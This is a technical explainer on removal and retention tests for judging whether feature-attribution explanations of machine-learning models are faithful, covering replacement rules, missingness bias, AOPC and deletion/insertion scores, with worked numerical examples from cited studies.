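# Relevance and sufficiency of input features in removal and retention tests

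## What removal and retention tests ask

Removal tests and retention tests are experiments to find out which parts of an input a trained machine-learning model relied on for one particular output. In a removal test, the experimenter takes out some parts of the input and measures how much the output changes. In a retention test, the experimenter keeps only those parts and measures how closely the output matches the original. Both require only the model's outputs on altered inputs. Researchers use them mostly to check explanations produced by other methods.

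A developer who trusts a wrong explanation of a model's output will repair the wrong thing, and a clinician may accept a diagnosis that rests on an irrelevant mark in a scan. In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must give the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, interpret the rules as requiring those reasons to match the real basis of the decision. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, rather than how plausible it looks to a person. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence, treat agreement with the human marks as a sign of plausibility only. A model can reach the right answer from words that no annotator would have picked.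 There is no record of the model's true reasons to compare an explanation against, so faithfulness has to be tested using the model itself.

### From an input to a selected set

The model f takes an input x made up of features x₁, …, x_d, each of which the experimenter can keep or remove. A feature might be a pixel or patch of an image, a word in a sentence, or a value in a row of a table. Many models output several numbers, so the experimenter chooses one as f(x). For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the class that the model predicted for x, and that class stays fixed while the input changes.

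An attribution is a list of d scores, one per feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as the answer to a user who asks which features mattered and by how much. Dozens of methods compute such lists, and one reason to test them is that they often disagree about the same prediction.

A removal or retention test needs a set of features, but an attribution only gives each feature a score. The usual way to get a set is top-k selection, which takes the k features with the highest scores. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an attribution scores "superb" highest and "acting" second. With k = 2, the selected set is "superb" and "acting".

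Whoever runs the test has to choose k. DeYoung and colleagues set it, for each dataset, to the average number of words that people had marked as evidence, and they acknowledge that having to fix a threshold is a drawback. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages retention results over sets that hold 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words. Either way, top-k selection ignores the sizes of the scores, so once "superb" is in the set, it makes no difference whether its score was twice that of "acting" or a hundred times.

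### The two questions

A removal test deletes the two selected words, keeps the rest of the sentence, and checks whether the output changes. A retention test keeps only those two words and checks whether the output stays about the same. Suppose the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.35 in the removal test and from 0.90 to 0.80 in the retention test. Then the selected words contributed substantially to the prediction in that sentence, and they are nearly enough to produce it on their own.

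DeYoung and colleagues gave the two questions names that much later work has kept. The removal test measures comprehensiveness, which is whether the selection included all the features needed for the prediction. The retention test measures sufficiency, which is whether the selected features are enough for the model to reach the same output. Other authors use "necessity" instead of "comprehensiveness", and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the same score "sensitivity".

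The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" come from logic, where they are converses: if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this fails for causes. Oxygen is a necessary cause of a fire, but the fire is not a sufficient cause of oxygen. Removal and retention tests use the causal sense, since the experimenter changes the input and observes the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator removes one circumstance and looks for a change in the result.

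The name "sufficiency" confuses many readers because the score is a loss in DeYoung and colleagues' definition and in most work that follows it. It is the output on the full input minus the output on the kept features, so lower is better, as Hase and colleagues state. In the review example it is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and a selection that preserved nothing would score close to 0.90. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies sufficiency and comprehensiveness to language models, takes a high sufficiency score as a sign that the features are *not* sufficient. The score is negative when the model is more confident on the kept features than on the full input. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 in the example, and higher is better.

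### "Or" and "and"

Removal and retention tests measure two different quantities, rather than a single one called importance. Two small models show the difference. Each takes two features with value 0 or 1, the input is (1,1), and a removed feature is set to 0.

| What remains of the input | x₁ or x₂ | x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| both features (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| only x₁ (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| only x₂ (0,1) | 1 | 0 |
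| neither (0,0) | 0 | 0 |

Removing a set of features means keeping its complement, so both tests use the same four rows. In the "or" model, either feature alone is enough for the output 1, so removing one changes nothing and only removing both lowers the output. In the "and" model, removing either feature changes the output to 0, so neither alone is enough for the output 1. In the terms of *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026), x₁ = 1 is a sufficient but unnecessary cause of the output under "or", and a necessary but insufficient one under "and".

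Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone with high debt or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. Removing either feature alone doesn't change the decision, so a refusal notice that listed only the features whose individual removal changes the decision would be blank.

An attribution can hide the difference altogether. The Shapley value, one of the most common attribution rules, is the average change in the output when a feature is added to the input, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. Under "or", adding x₁ changes the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. Under "and", the changes are 0 and 1. The average is ½ in both cases, so both models get the same scores, (½, ½). In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) test attributions on datasets built from "and" and "or" gates, and point out more generally that important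 information is lost when interactions between inputs have to fit into one score per input.

The "or" model is a case of redundancy, where features duplicate one another's effect, and the "and" model is a case of interaction, where features have an effect only together. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) measured how each affects the scores. Their first model computes 0.7·(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3·(x₃ or x₄), and their second replaces each "or" with "and". Both models output 1 at (1,1,1,1). The team removed the features one at a time, averaged the four resulting drops in output, and searched all removal orders for the best possible scores. The best comprehensiveness is the largest average drop that any order produces. The best sufficiency is the smallest, because removing features that cause no loss keeps the important ones in place.

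| Model | Best comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Best sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "or" gates | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| "and" gates | 0.925 | 0.65 |

With "or" gates, removing the first feature, whichever it is, leaves the output unchanged because its partner is still present. This limits how high the comprehensiveness score can go. With "and" gates, the first removal lowers the output by at least 0.3, which limits how low the sufficiency score can go. These limits apply to every attribution, however faithful it is.

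The tests can also disagree about which of two explanations is better. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model, again at (1,1,1,1) with 0 in place of removed features, and compare three selected pairs. With their numbers rescaled so that the full input gives an output of 1, the results are these:

| Selected pair | Output with only the pair kept | Output with the pair removed |
|---|---|---|
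| features 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Features 2 and 3 do best on the retention test, while features 3 and 4 do best on the removal test. The tests disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so erratic model behaviour is not the cause. Removing a single feature lowers the output most when that feature is 1 or 2 (by 0.60 and 0.15), so a one-at-a-time ranking would select those two. Yet as a pair (top row) they do worst on both tests.

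### How much, and whether

In the two-feature models, the output either stays at 1 or drops to 0, so every change has the same size. When the output is a probability, changes vary in size, and graded relevance differs from yes-or-no relevance. Graded relevance is the size of the change, such as the 0.55 drop in the review's output after removing the two words. Yes-or-no relevance needs a change threshold ε, the largest change in output that still counts as no change. A selected set is sufficient if the output on the kept features is within ε of the original. Keeping only "acting superb" changed the output by 0.10, so this fragment is sufficient at ε = 0.15 but not at ε = 0.05.

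Another yes-or-no criterion for classifiers is whether the predicted class stays the same, regardless of its probability. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, search for small sets of pixels that preserve a photograph's predicted class when everything else is masked. Their sets averaged about 4 percent of the image. In one case, the model labelled a photograph "washbasin" with confidence 0.6, and a very small patch kept that label with confidence 0.04. Because the class can stay the same despite such a large drop in confidence, they add a stricter version in which the kept pixels must also reach a stated fraction of the original confidence.

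They also found that a set of features can pass a retention test while a larger set containing it fails. A few pixels of a ladybug photograph were enough for the model to answer "ladybug", but adding a handful more from the same photograph changed the answer to a young newt. Passing a retention test shows that the features are sufficient for one way of filling in the rest of the input, which is a much weaker claim than sufficiency for every way of filling it in.

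"Necessary" also has more than one definition. For Kelly and Chockler, a set of features is necessary if masking it changes the class. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which removing the set must bring the output down to within ε of its baseline value (the average output after replacing every feature). In the "or" model of Edin and colleagues, removing x₁ and x₂ leaves an output of 0.3. If outputs above 0.5 count as "yes", the removal changes the decision, so the pair is necessary under the first definition. It is not necessary under the second at ε = 0.1, because the output with every feature at 0 would be 0.

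### Four choices behind every result

Covert and colleagues sorted 26 explanation methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The choices are independent, so any combination is possible. A test that gives a verdict on a set of features involves four choices, and changing any one of them can reverse the verdict.

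1. The replacement rule. Most models need a value for every feature, as Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, note, so "removing" a feature means putting something in its place. If the replacement in the two-feature models were 1 instead of 0, no removal would alter the input (1,1) at all. Neither feature would ever matter, and the empty set would be sufficient.

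2. The output measured. It may be the predicted class, its probability, or the raw score from which the model computes the probability. The washbasin patch is sufficient for the class and far from sufficient for the probability.

3. The threshold. In Edin and colleagues' "or" model, x₁ alone yields 0.7 out of 1. It is a sufficient set at ε = 0.3 and an insufficient one at ε = 0.2.

4. How sets are chosen. An experimenter can try features one at a time, take the top k of an attribution, or search for a set that passes. One-at-a-time removal finds nothing relevant in "x₁ or x₂", and removal of the pair takes the whole output away.

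## How features are removed from an input

Removing a feature usually means replacing it, because most models can't run on an input with missing values. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, so it can't compute an output if a feature has no value. Convolutional networks, a standard design for image models, slide small filters across a grid of pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that pixels can't be left out of this grid.

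### The restricted prediction

Let S be the set of features to keep, and x_S their values in the original input. The restricted prediction, written f(x_S), is the model's output when those values stay fixed and a replacement rule supplies the rest. Some rules allow many possible fill-ins, and the restricted prediction is then the average output over them. Lin and colleagues cover three of the most common rules with one formula:

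f(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where X_rest follows a distribution q.

Choosing a rule means choosing q, the probability distribution over fill-ins. In the simplest case, q always gives the same fixed value. A retention test compares f(x) with the restricted prediction that keeps only the selected features, and a removal test compares f(x) with the restricted prediction that keeps only the other features.

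The "and" model outputs 1 only at (1,1). If x₁ = 1 is kept and x₂ is removed, the restricted prediction depends on the removal rule. It is 0 if the rule sets x₂ to 0 and 1 if the rule sets x₂ to 1. If the rule picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the restricted prediction is 0.5, a value the model itself never outputs.

Covert and colleagues also require that the restricted prediction not depend on the original values of the removed features. Two photographs that agree on every kept pixel should get the same restricted prediction, even if their removed pixels differ. Several popular removal rules do not meet this condition.

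### What each rule measures

| Replacement rule | What goes in place of a removed feature | What the test then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Zero, black, grey or the dataset average | The effect of having this value instead of that one |
| Blur or local mean | A smoothed version of the same region | Dependence on fine detail |
| Noise | Random numbers, added to the old value or put in its place | Sensitivity to disturbance |
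| Token deletion | Nothing, so the text gets shorter | The output for a shorter text |
| Marginal sampling | Values from randomly chosen examples | The average output when the removed features have no connection to the kept ones |
| Conditional sampling | Values that occur together with the kept features | The output to expect from knowing only the kept features |
| Generative inpainting | New content that a generative model fits to the surroundings | The output for one plausible completion |

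When a feature is replaced with a fixed value, every result is a comparison with that value. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from the chosen baseline. Conversely, blacking out a background patch in a brain scan with a black background changes nothing, so the test would find no dependence on that patch even if the model relied on its being black. Sarpong and Commey show the effect on attributions, using the "and" model at (1,1). They use integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from a reference to the input. It correctly gives the features ½ each when the reference is (0,0), and 0 and 1 when the reference is (1,0), because only the second feature then changes along the path.

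Blurring violates Covert and colleagues' condition because a blurred patch still depends on what the patch showed. They note that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. Filling a region with its own average colour has a similar weakness. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring over segments of an image, including black, white, pink and a random colour for each segment. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the model than any single colour, and the gap grew as segments got smaller, since the pixels in smaller segments are more alike.

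Text offers more options, because language models accept inputs of different lengths. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, language models they had trained to classify text. They deleted the word, replaced it with the mask token used in pre-training, set its internal vector to zero, averaged over replacement words proposed by a language model, or changed the attention mask to stop the model from using the word's position. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random and measured how much accuracy fell, using ten trained copies of each model per dataset.

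The attention mask and the mask token lowered accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask with RoBERTa, and the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token with BERT. Averaging over proposed words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it produces the most natural sentences. A likely reason is that the proposed words add evidence of their own. In "the acting is ___", a language model may suggest "terrible" as readily as "superb". Hase and colleagues interpret lower accuracy as a sign that the altered inputs are less familiar to the model, but accuracy also falls when a method removes evidence as intended.

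### Marginal and conditional sampling

Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's income, and the data also include rent, which closely follows income. A retention test keeps the rent and removes the income. Marginal sampling fills in the incomes of randomly chosen applicants, so the restricted prediction is the model's average output and the rent appears uninformative. Conditional sampling fills in the incomes of applicants who pay about the same rent, so the restricted prediction is close to the original output and the rent counts as a sufficient set, even though the model never uses it.

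Whether the marginal or conditional result is the right answer depends on what the person running the test wants to know. An engineer checking which columns the model's code uses should prefer the marginal result. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) note in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that breaking the link between kept and removed features permits a causal reading. Someone who wants to know how much the rent reveals about the decision should prefer the conditional result. Covert and colleagues favor conditional sampling, arguing that it is the only removal rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

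Marginal sampling also produces combinations that never occur, such as a very high rent paid out of a very low income. Lin and colleagues prove that if two models agree on all realistic inputs, conditional sampling gives them identical restricted predictions. Fixed values and marginal sampling guarantee this only if the models agree on every possible input. A dishonest developer can therefore build a model that uses race for real applicants but switches to a harmless rule for the unrealistic combinations that a test generates. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that built such models to hide a feature's influence from LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, and later work that used conditional sampling to reveal it.

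Conditional sampling requires the true distribution of the missing features, which is unknown and difficult to estimate accurately. The restricted prediction can also be less stable. Lin and colleagues assume that the model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. With fixed values or marginal sampling, the same limit applies to the restricted prediction. With conditional sampling, the limit rises to L + 2BM, where B is the maximum magnitude of the output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features shifts as the kept ones change. If the features are independent, M is zero and the limit remains L.

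For images, generative inpainting is the practical substitute for conditional sampling. It usually draws only one or a few completions, because each requires another run of the model. A single completion can mislead because, as Blücher and colleagues observe, whatever the generator paints in belongs to some class and pushes the output towards that class.

How much of the input is removed can matter as much as what replaces it. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines models that use ultrasound video to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The experimenters removed the ventricle, the chamber that does the pumping, either from only the two frames that experts had annotated, which left it visible in the rest of the video, or from the whole clip. The two versions led to opposite conclusions about whether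 the model uses the ventricle at all.

### A linear model with two answers

These disagreements occur even in a linear model with two features, not only in complex neural networks. For example, the model f = −2x₁ − x₂ outputs 7 for the input (−1, −5). The table shows the average change in output when one feature is removed.

| Replacement rule | Feature 1 removed | Feature 2 removed |
|---|---|---|
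| Set the value to 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Add uniform noise between 0 and 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Replace the value with uniform noise between 0 and 1 | −3 | −5.5 |
| Set the value to a training average of (−4, −5) | +6 | 0 |

Setting each feature to 0 ranks feature 2 first because its value is far from 0. Adding noise shifts either feature by ½ on average, so the ranking depends only on the weights, and feature 1 comes first because its weight is larger. The last row uses an invented training average, and replacing feature 2 with it has no effect because feature 2 already has that value. All four rows correctly describe the same model at the same input.

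Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, turn this observation into two propositions about which attribution methods are optimal for linear models. They use the deletion score, which removes features from the highest-ranked down and adds up the outputs along the way, so that a lower total is better. The methods they consider reduce to two kinds of ranking when the model is linear with weights w:

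- Saliency (the gradient of the output) and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) both return the weights w.
- Gradient-Input (the gradient times the feature's value), integrated gradients, Occlusion (zeroing one feature at a time) and RISE (averaging outputs over random masks) all rank features by the product w·x.

The first proposition covers removal by setting features to zero. Each removal lowers the output by that feature's w·x, and that reduction carries through every later step, so removing the features with the largest w·x first gives the lowest total output. Gradient-Input, integrated gradients, Occlusion and RISE are therefore optimal. In the example, removing feature 2 first gives outputs of 2 and then 0, for a total of 2, while removing feature 1 first gives 5 and then 0, for a total of 5.

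The second proposition, that Saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal when the rule adds uniform noise, has a sign error as stated. Adding noise to a feature with weight w changes the output by w/2 on average, so removing the most negative weight first gives the lowest total, but the proof puts the largest weight first. In the example, Saliency's scores are −2 and −1, which rank feature 2 first and give outputs of 6.5 and 5.5, a total of 12. Removing feature 1 first gives 6 and 5.5, a total of 11.5. Ranking by the absolute value of the weight gives the right order here, but it would give the worst possible order in a model whose weights were all positive and different.

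The error doesn't affect the main conclusion. The best order depends on w·x under zeroing and on w alone under added noise, so an attribution method that is optimal for one rule can be outperformed under the other. A smaller mismatch is that the noise rules in Picard and colleagues' experiments replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them, and the table shows that the two can lead to different rankings.

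### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. The common objection to removing features this way is that when the output drops, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange appearance caused the drop. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak. They argue that the cause is clear for one particular trained model, because the experimenter replaced the features and that changed the output, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

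They trace the problem to what people take an explanation to mean. A person who hears that a word was important expects this to reflect what the model learned from data about that word. But training data hardly constrain the model's output on inputs unlike them, where it depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. Every importance score for this model is a difference from its output on that token, so the scores, and any test that evaluates them, partly depend on such accidents.

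This argument seems right, but it undermines only inferences from the model's behaviour to what the model learned. The test result still accurately describes that behaviour. Hase and colleagues' remedy is to include inputs with removed features in training.

### Missingness bias

Unfamiliar inputs can bias a model's outputs in a particular direction as well as make them more erratic, so averaging over many inputs does not remove all the error. Jain and colleagues showed this in 2022 by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and giving the results to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. As more patches were blacked out, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph covered in black squares somewhat resembles. They named this effect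 missingness bias.

The choice of patches made little difference. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions had little relation to the original content. The bias also affected explanations. LIME scores the regions of an image by blanking them in many random combinations, and Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours. The top-ranked regions for different colours agreed barely more than random selections would. When they tested the explanations by removing the top-ranked regions, random explanations changed the predictions about as fast as LIME's did, so the test didn't distinguish between them.

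*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical case. The paper's example is a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but answers "healthy" after irrelevant parts of the scan turn black, with the tumour still in view. The usual measure of missingness bias compares how often the model predicts each class on altered inputs and on clean ones:

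bias = Σ a_c · log(a_c / b_c), summed over the classes c,

where a_c is the share of altered inputs that the model assigns to class c, and b_c is the share of clean inputs. If a model answers "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on clean scans but answers "healthy" for 90 percent of the altered ones, the bias is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. A model with no shift scores 0.

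The formula can count correct behaviour as bias, because a good tumour classifier should predict "healthy" more often if some of the black patches cover tumours. The skew persists when the masks avoid the central patches, which are the most likely to contain the tumour, and this is more convincing evidence of bias. The formula can also miss errors, because two classes could swap half their members without changing any class's share.

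### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them as a set of tokens. An experimenter can therefore remove patches by leaving out their tokens, without putting anything in their place. Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, ViT-S. Its predictions stayed spread across the classes and often remained the same when large parts of the image were removed. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Removal tests on this model also distinguished its LIME explanations from random ones.

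This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, so it can't show that transformers are immune. The brain-scan classifier that output "healthy" was also a vision transformer, but its input had patches blacked out rather than tokens dropped. Convolutional networks also differ in how vulnerable they are. Blücher and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet50 with the same architecture but different training. The standard version lost confidence quickly when patches were replaced with the dataset's average colour, while the other, whose training included heavily altered images, still predicted the right class with much of the picture covered. Jain and colleagues found that retraining ResNet-50 on images with missing patches reduced its bias. Training seems to matter at least as much as architecture, and how strange an altered image looks to a person is a poor guide to how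 a given model will respond.

### How the rule changes the ranking of methods

Picard and colleagues checked whether the attribution method that wins a removal test depends on the replacement rule. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 validation images, and repeated the deletion test under different rules. Their full set has 11:

- a single value: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean colour or its median colour;
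- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- the mean colour of the image itself;
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- a scrambled magnitude or phase of the image's frequency components.

The deletion ranking changed greatly from rule to rule, and the same happened on a vision transformer. A researcher who wanted a particular method to rank first could look for a rule that favours it.

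Blücher and colleagues had found much the same with different choices. They combined five replacement rules, four sizes of image segment and the two versions of ResNet50 into 40 set-ups, and used each to rank five attribution methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet images. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important segments first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. A score that combines both removal orders reduced the number to 7. Picard and colleagues tried this combined score with 10 rules and 12 attribution methods and found it still unstable. They attribute this to having included rules that remove more information.

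The removal rule inside an attribution method has similarly unpredictable effects. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests one method with different reference images on two models. Most constant colours gave results close to those from a black image. Uniform noise reduced the overlap between the highlighted region and the object by 31 percent on EVA-02, a vision transformer, but gave the best overlap of any reference image on ResNet101, a convolutional network.

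Insertion looked more reliable than deletion in Picard and colleagues' experiments. The insertion test starts from a completely replaced image and restores the most important pixels first, so a faster rise in the output is better. Across 14,000 explanations and all 11 rules on the ResNet50, the ranking of methods barely changed. To find out why, the team measured how unfamiliar each intermediate image was to the model, using the distance between the model's internal representations of that image and the nearest training example. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution by this measure. Deletion starts from the intact photograph, and most of its score accumulates before the image becomes so unfamiliar.

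Their explanation is that insertion gives the best score to whichever method makes the image familiar again in the fewest steps. That would make the ranking stable without making it a measure of faithfulness. The insertion ranking was somewhat less stable on the vision transformer, with 9 rules and 6,000 explanations.

### Removing information and staying realistic

Picard and colleagues propose that a replacement rule should remove the information in a region and keep the image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the model's raw class scores fall as the rule replaces more of the image, and closeness by the image's distance from the nearest training example. None of the 11 rules did well on both measures. Rules that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. Some rules also failed to remove information completely, as the ResNet50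 confidently assigned classes to images made entirely of filler.

Generative inpainting seems promising as a way to fill in removed segments. In Blücher and colleagues' comparison, inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, preserved the original prediction best when they removed segments at random. The results were close to those of dropping tokens in a vision transformer. Patches from other training photographs did poorly because their content contradicted the rest of the image. Blücher and colleagues treat a well-preserved prediction as evidence that the altered images are reliable, but a method that removed nothing would also preserve predictions perfectly.

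Picard and colleagues illustrate this point with a photograph of a husky that a model recognises by the snow behind it. The explanation correctly marks the snow and the test removes it, but the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The output does not change, so a correct explanation fails the test. In another example, a random selection of pixels and a structured one led to nearly the same reconstruction and identical deletion scores.

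In the husky example, inpainting gives the wrong answer if the aim is to find out which pixels the model relied on, just as conditional sampling did with rent and income. The result is not a defect if the aim is to find out what the rest of the photograph reveals, because the snow can be predicted from its surroundings and removing it loses no information.

Picard and colleagues instead make a separate filler for each model. They reason that grey or black may carry information for a network even though it looks empty to people. Their optimisation procedure searches for an image that brings the activations in the model's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, leaving the final layer almost nothing to base a class on. To keep the image natural, the procedure fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the average for real photographs and adjusts only the phases. The images differ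 widely between the nine models they tried, which supports the view that no single filler is neutral for all of them.

In their plots, this filler achieves a better trade-off than the standard rules, suppressing the class scores more effectively and staying closer to the training data. Some of that advantage is built in, because the procedure drives the final layer's input to zero and the removal measure is based on the scores that layer computes. The distance measure is also limited by design, since zero activations can't be further from the nearest training example than the length of the smallest activation vector in the training set. Both guarantees apply to the complete filler image, but most steps of a deletion test mix pieces of it with a real photograph. A better trade-off also doesn't show that this filler ranks attribution methods correctly.

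## Scores that summarise a removal or retention test

A removal or retention test gives one model output for each set of features removed or kept. To compare attribution methods over thousands of inputs, experimenters need a single score per method, and most of the scores in use come from three papers published between 2015 and 2019. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues still describe altering the input as a common way to evaluate explanations, although they doubt its reliability.

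### The formulas

Let T_k be the k features with the highest attribution scores. DeYoung and colleagues define two differences:

comprehensiveness at k = f(x) − f(x without T_k)

sufficiency at k = f(x) − f(T_k alone)

Both depend on k, so they also average each one over five sizes: the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words. The averaging comes from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, removed image regions one after another, most relevant first, and plotted the output after each removal. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop in output:

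AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without T_k)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L.

They then average this over all images. If a method ranks the relevant regions first, the curve falls steeply and the AOPC is large. Each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, which they overwrote with random values. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7 percent of the image, so their score covers only the start of the curve. This suited them because they didn't care how a method ordered the irrelevant regions.

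Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, instead measure the area under the curve. This gives the deletion and insertion scores described in the previous section, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. The two scores use different replacement rules, a constant colour for deletion and a blurred canvas for insertion. In insertion, an oval patch on a plain canvas can look like a balloon to a classifier, and blurring makes such accidents rarer. In deletion, blurring a small region removes too little, because a good classifier fills in the detail from the surroundings.

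If the deletion score and AOPC use the same steps and replacement rule, they rank attribution methods identically. The deletion score is then essentially the average output along the curve, and AOPC is f(x) minus that average, where f(x) doesn't depend on the attribution. The insertion score and averaged sufficiency are related in the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose the full input gives an output of 0.90. Removing the top feature gives 0.60, and removing the top two gives 0.20. Keeping only the top feature gives 0.55, and keeping only the top two gives 0.85.

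| | k = 1 | k = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with the top k removed (deletion curve) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Output with only the top k kept (insertion curve) | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The average depends on whether the formula includes step 0, where nothing is missing and the drop is zero. Samek and colleagues' formula includes it, so the AOPC here is (0 + 0.30 + 0.70)/3, or about 0.33. DeYoung and colleagues' formula also starts at step 0. Edin and colleagues start at step 1 and would get 0.50 from the same outputs. This difference alone may make numbers from different papers incomparable.

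Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the model's outputs on complementary inputs. At k = 2, comprehensiveness uses the output with the top two features removed, and sufficiency uses the output with only those two kept. One output doesn't generally determine the other, so neither score can be computed from the other. The exception is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. In that case, the two scores sum to the same value at every k, which is f(x) minus the output with every feature removed. In the example they sum to 0.65 at k = 1 and 0.75 at k = 2, so the features must interact.

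Because the two kinds of test use different inputs, they also favour different kinds of attribution. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduces a method that scores image regions by the statistical dependence between masking them and the model's output. It tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, varying how finely each image was divided. Sharper maps scored better on deletion and more diffuse maps scored better on insertion, probably because a diffuse map restores more secondary evidence early. A developer could therefore improve either score by changing how finely the method divides the image, without learning anything new about the model.

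Comprehensiveness also depends on whether words are ranked by the signed or absolute value of their attributions. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), an applied study that uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency, ranks them by absolute value. In "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the word "drags" counts against the class "positive" and may have a large negative score. Ranking by absolute value would then remove it early, which raises the output and lowers comprehensiveness, while ranking by signed value would remove it last. The study also describes comprehensiveness as naturally rising with the share of words removed, but this is only a tendency, since removing "drags" would lower it.

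### Why raw scores mislead across models

DeYoung and colleagues report scores for randomly ordered words alongside those for each attribution method, and the scale of these scores shifts between datasets and models. On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, LIME had the best averaged sufficiency, 0.389 (lower is better). On film reviews, with a different trained model, a random order scored 0.330. Taken alone, these two numbers would suggest that a random order explains the film-review model more faithfully than LIME explains the e-SNLI model.

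Edin and colleagues trace this problem to the model, because each model has its own lowest and highest possible AOPC on a given input. They show this with the "or" and "and" models from the first section and two linear models. All four output 1 at (1,1,1,1) and 0 at (0,0,0,0).

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
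| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

As before, the highest AOPC is the best possible comprehensiveness and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency. For the linear models, the correct attributions are the weights. Removing the first model's features in order of weight lowers its output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both sets of attributions are correct, but the second scores better because its model relies mostly on one feature.

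The problem is greater in the last two rows, where even the worst possible ranking for the "and" model has a higher AOPC (0.65) than the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

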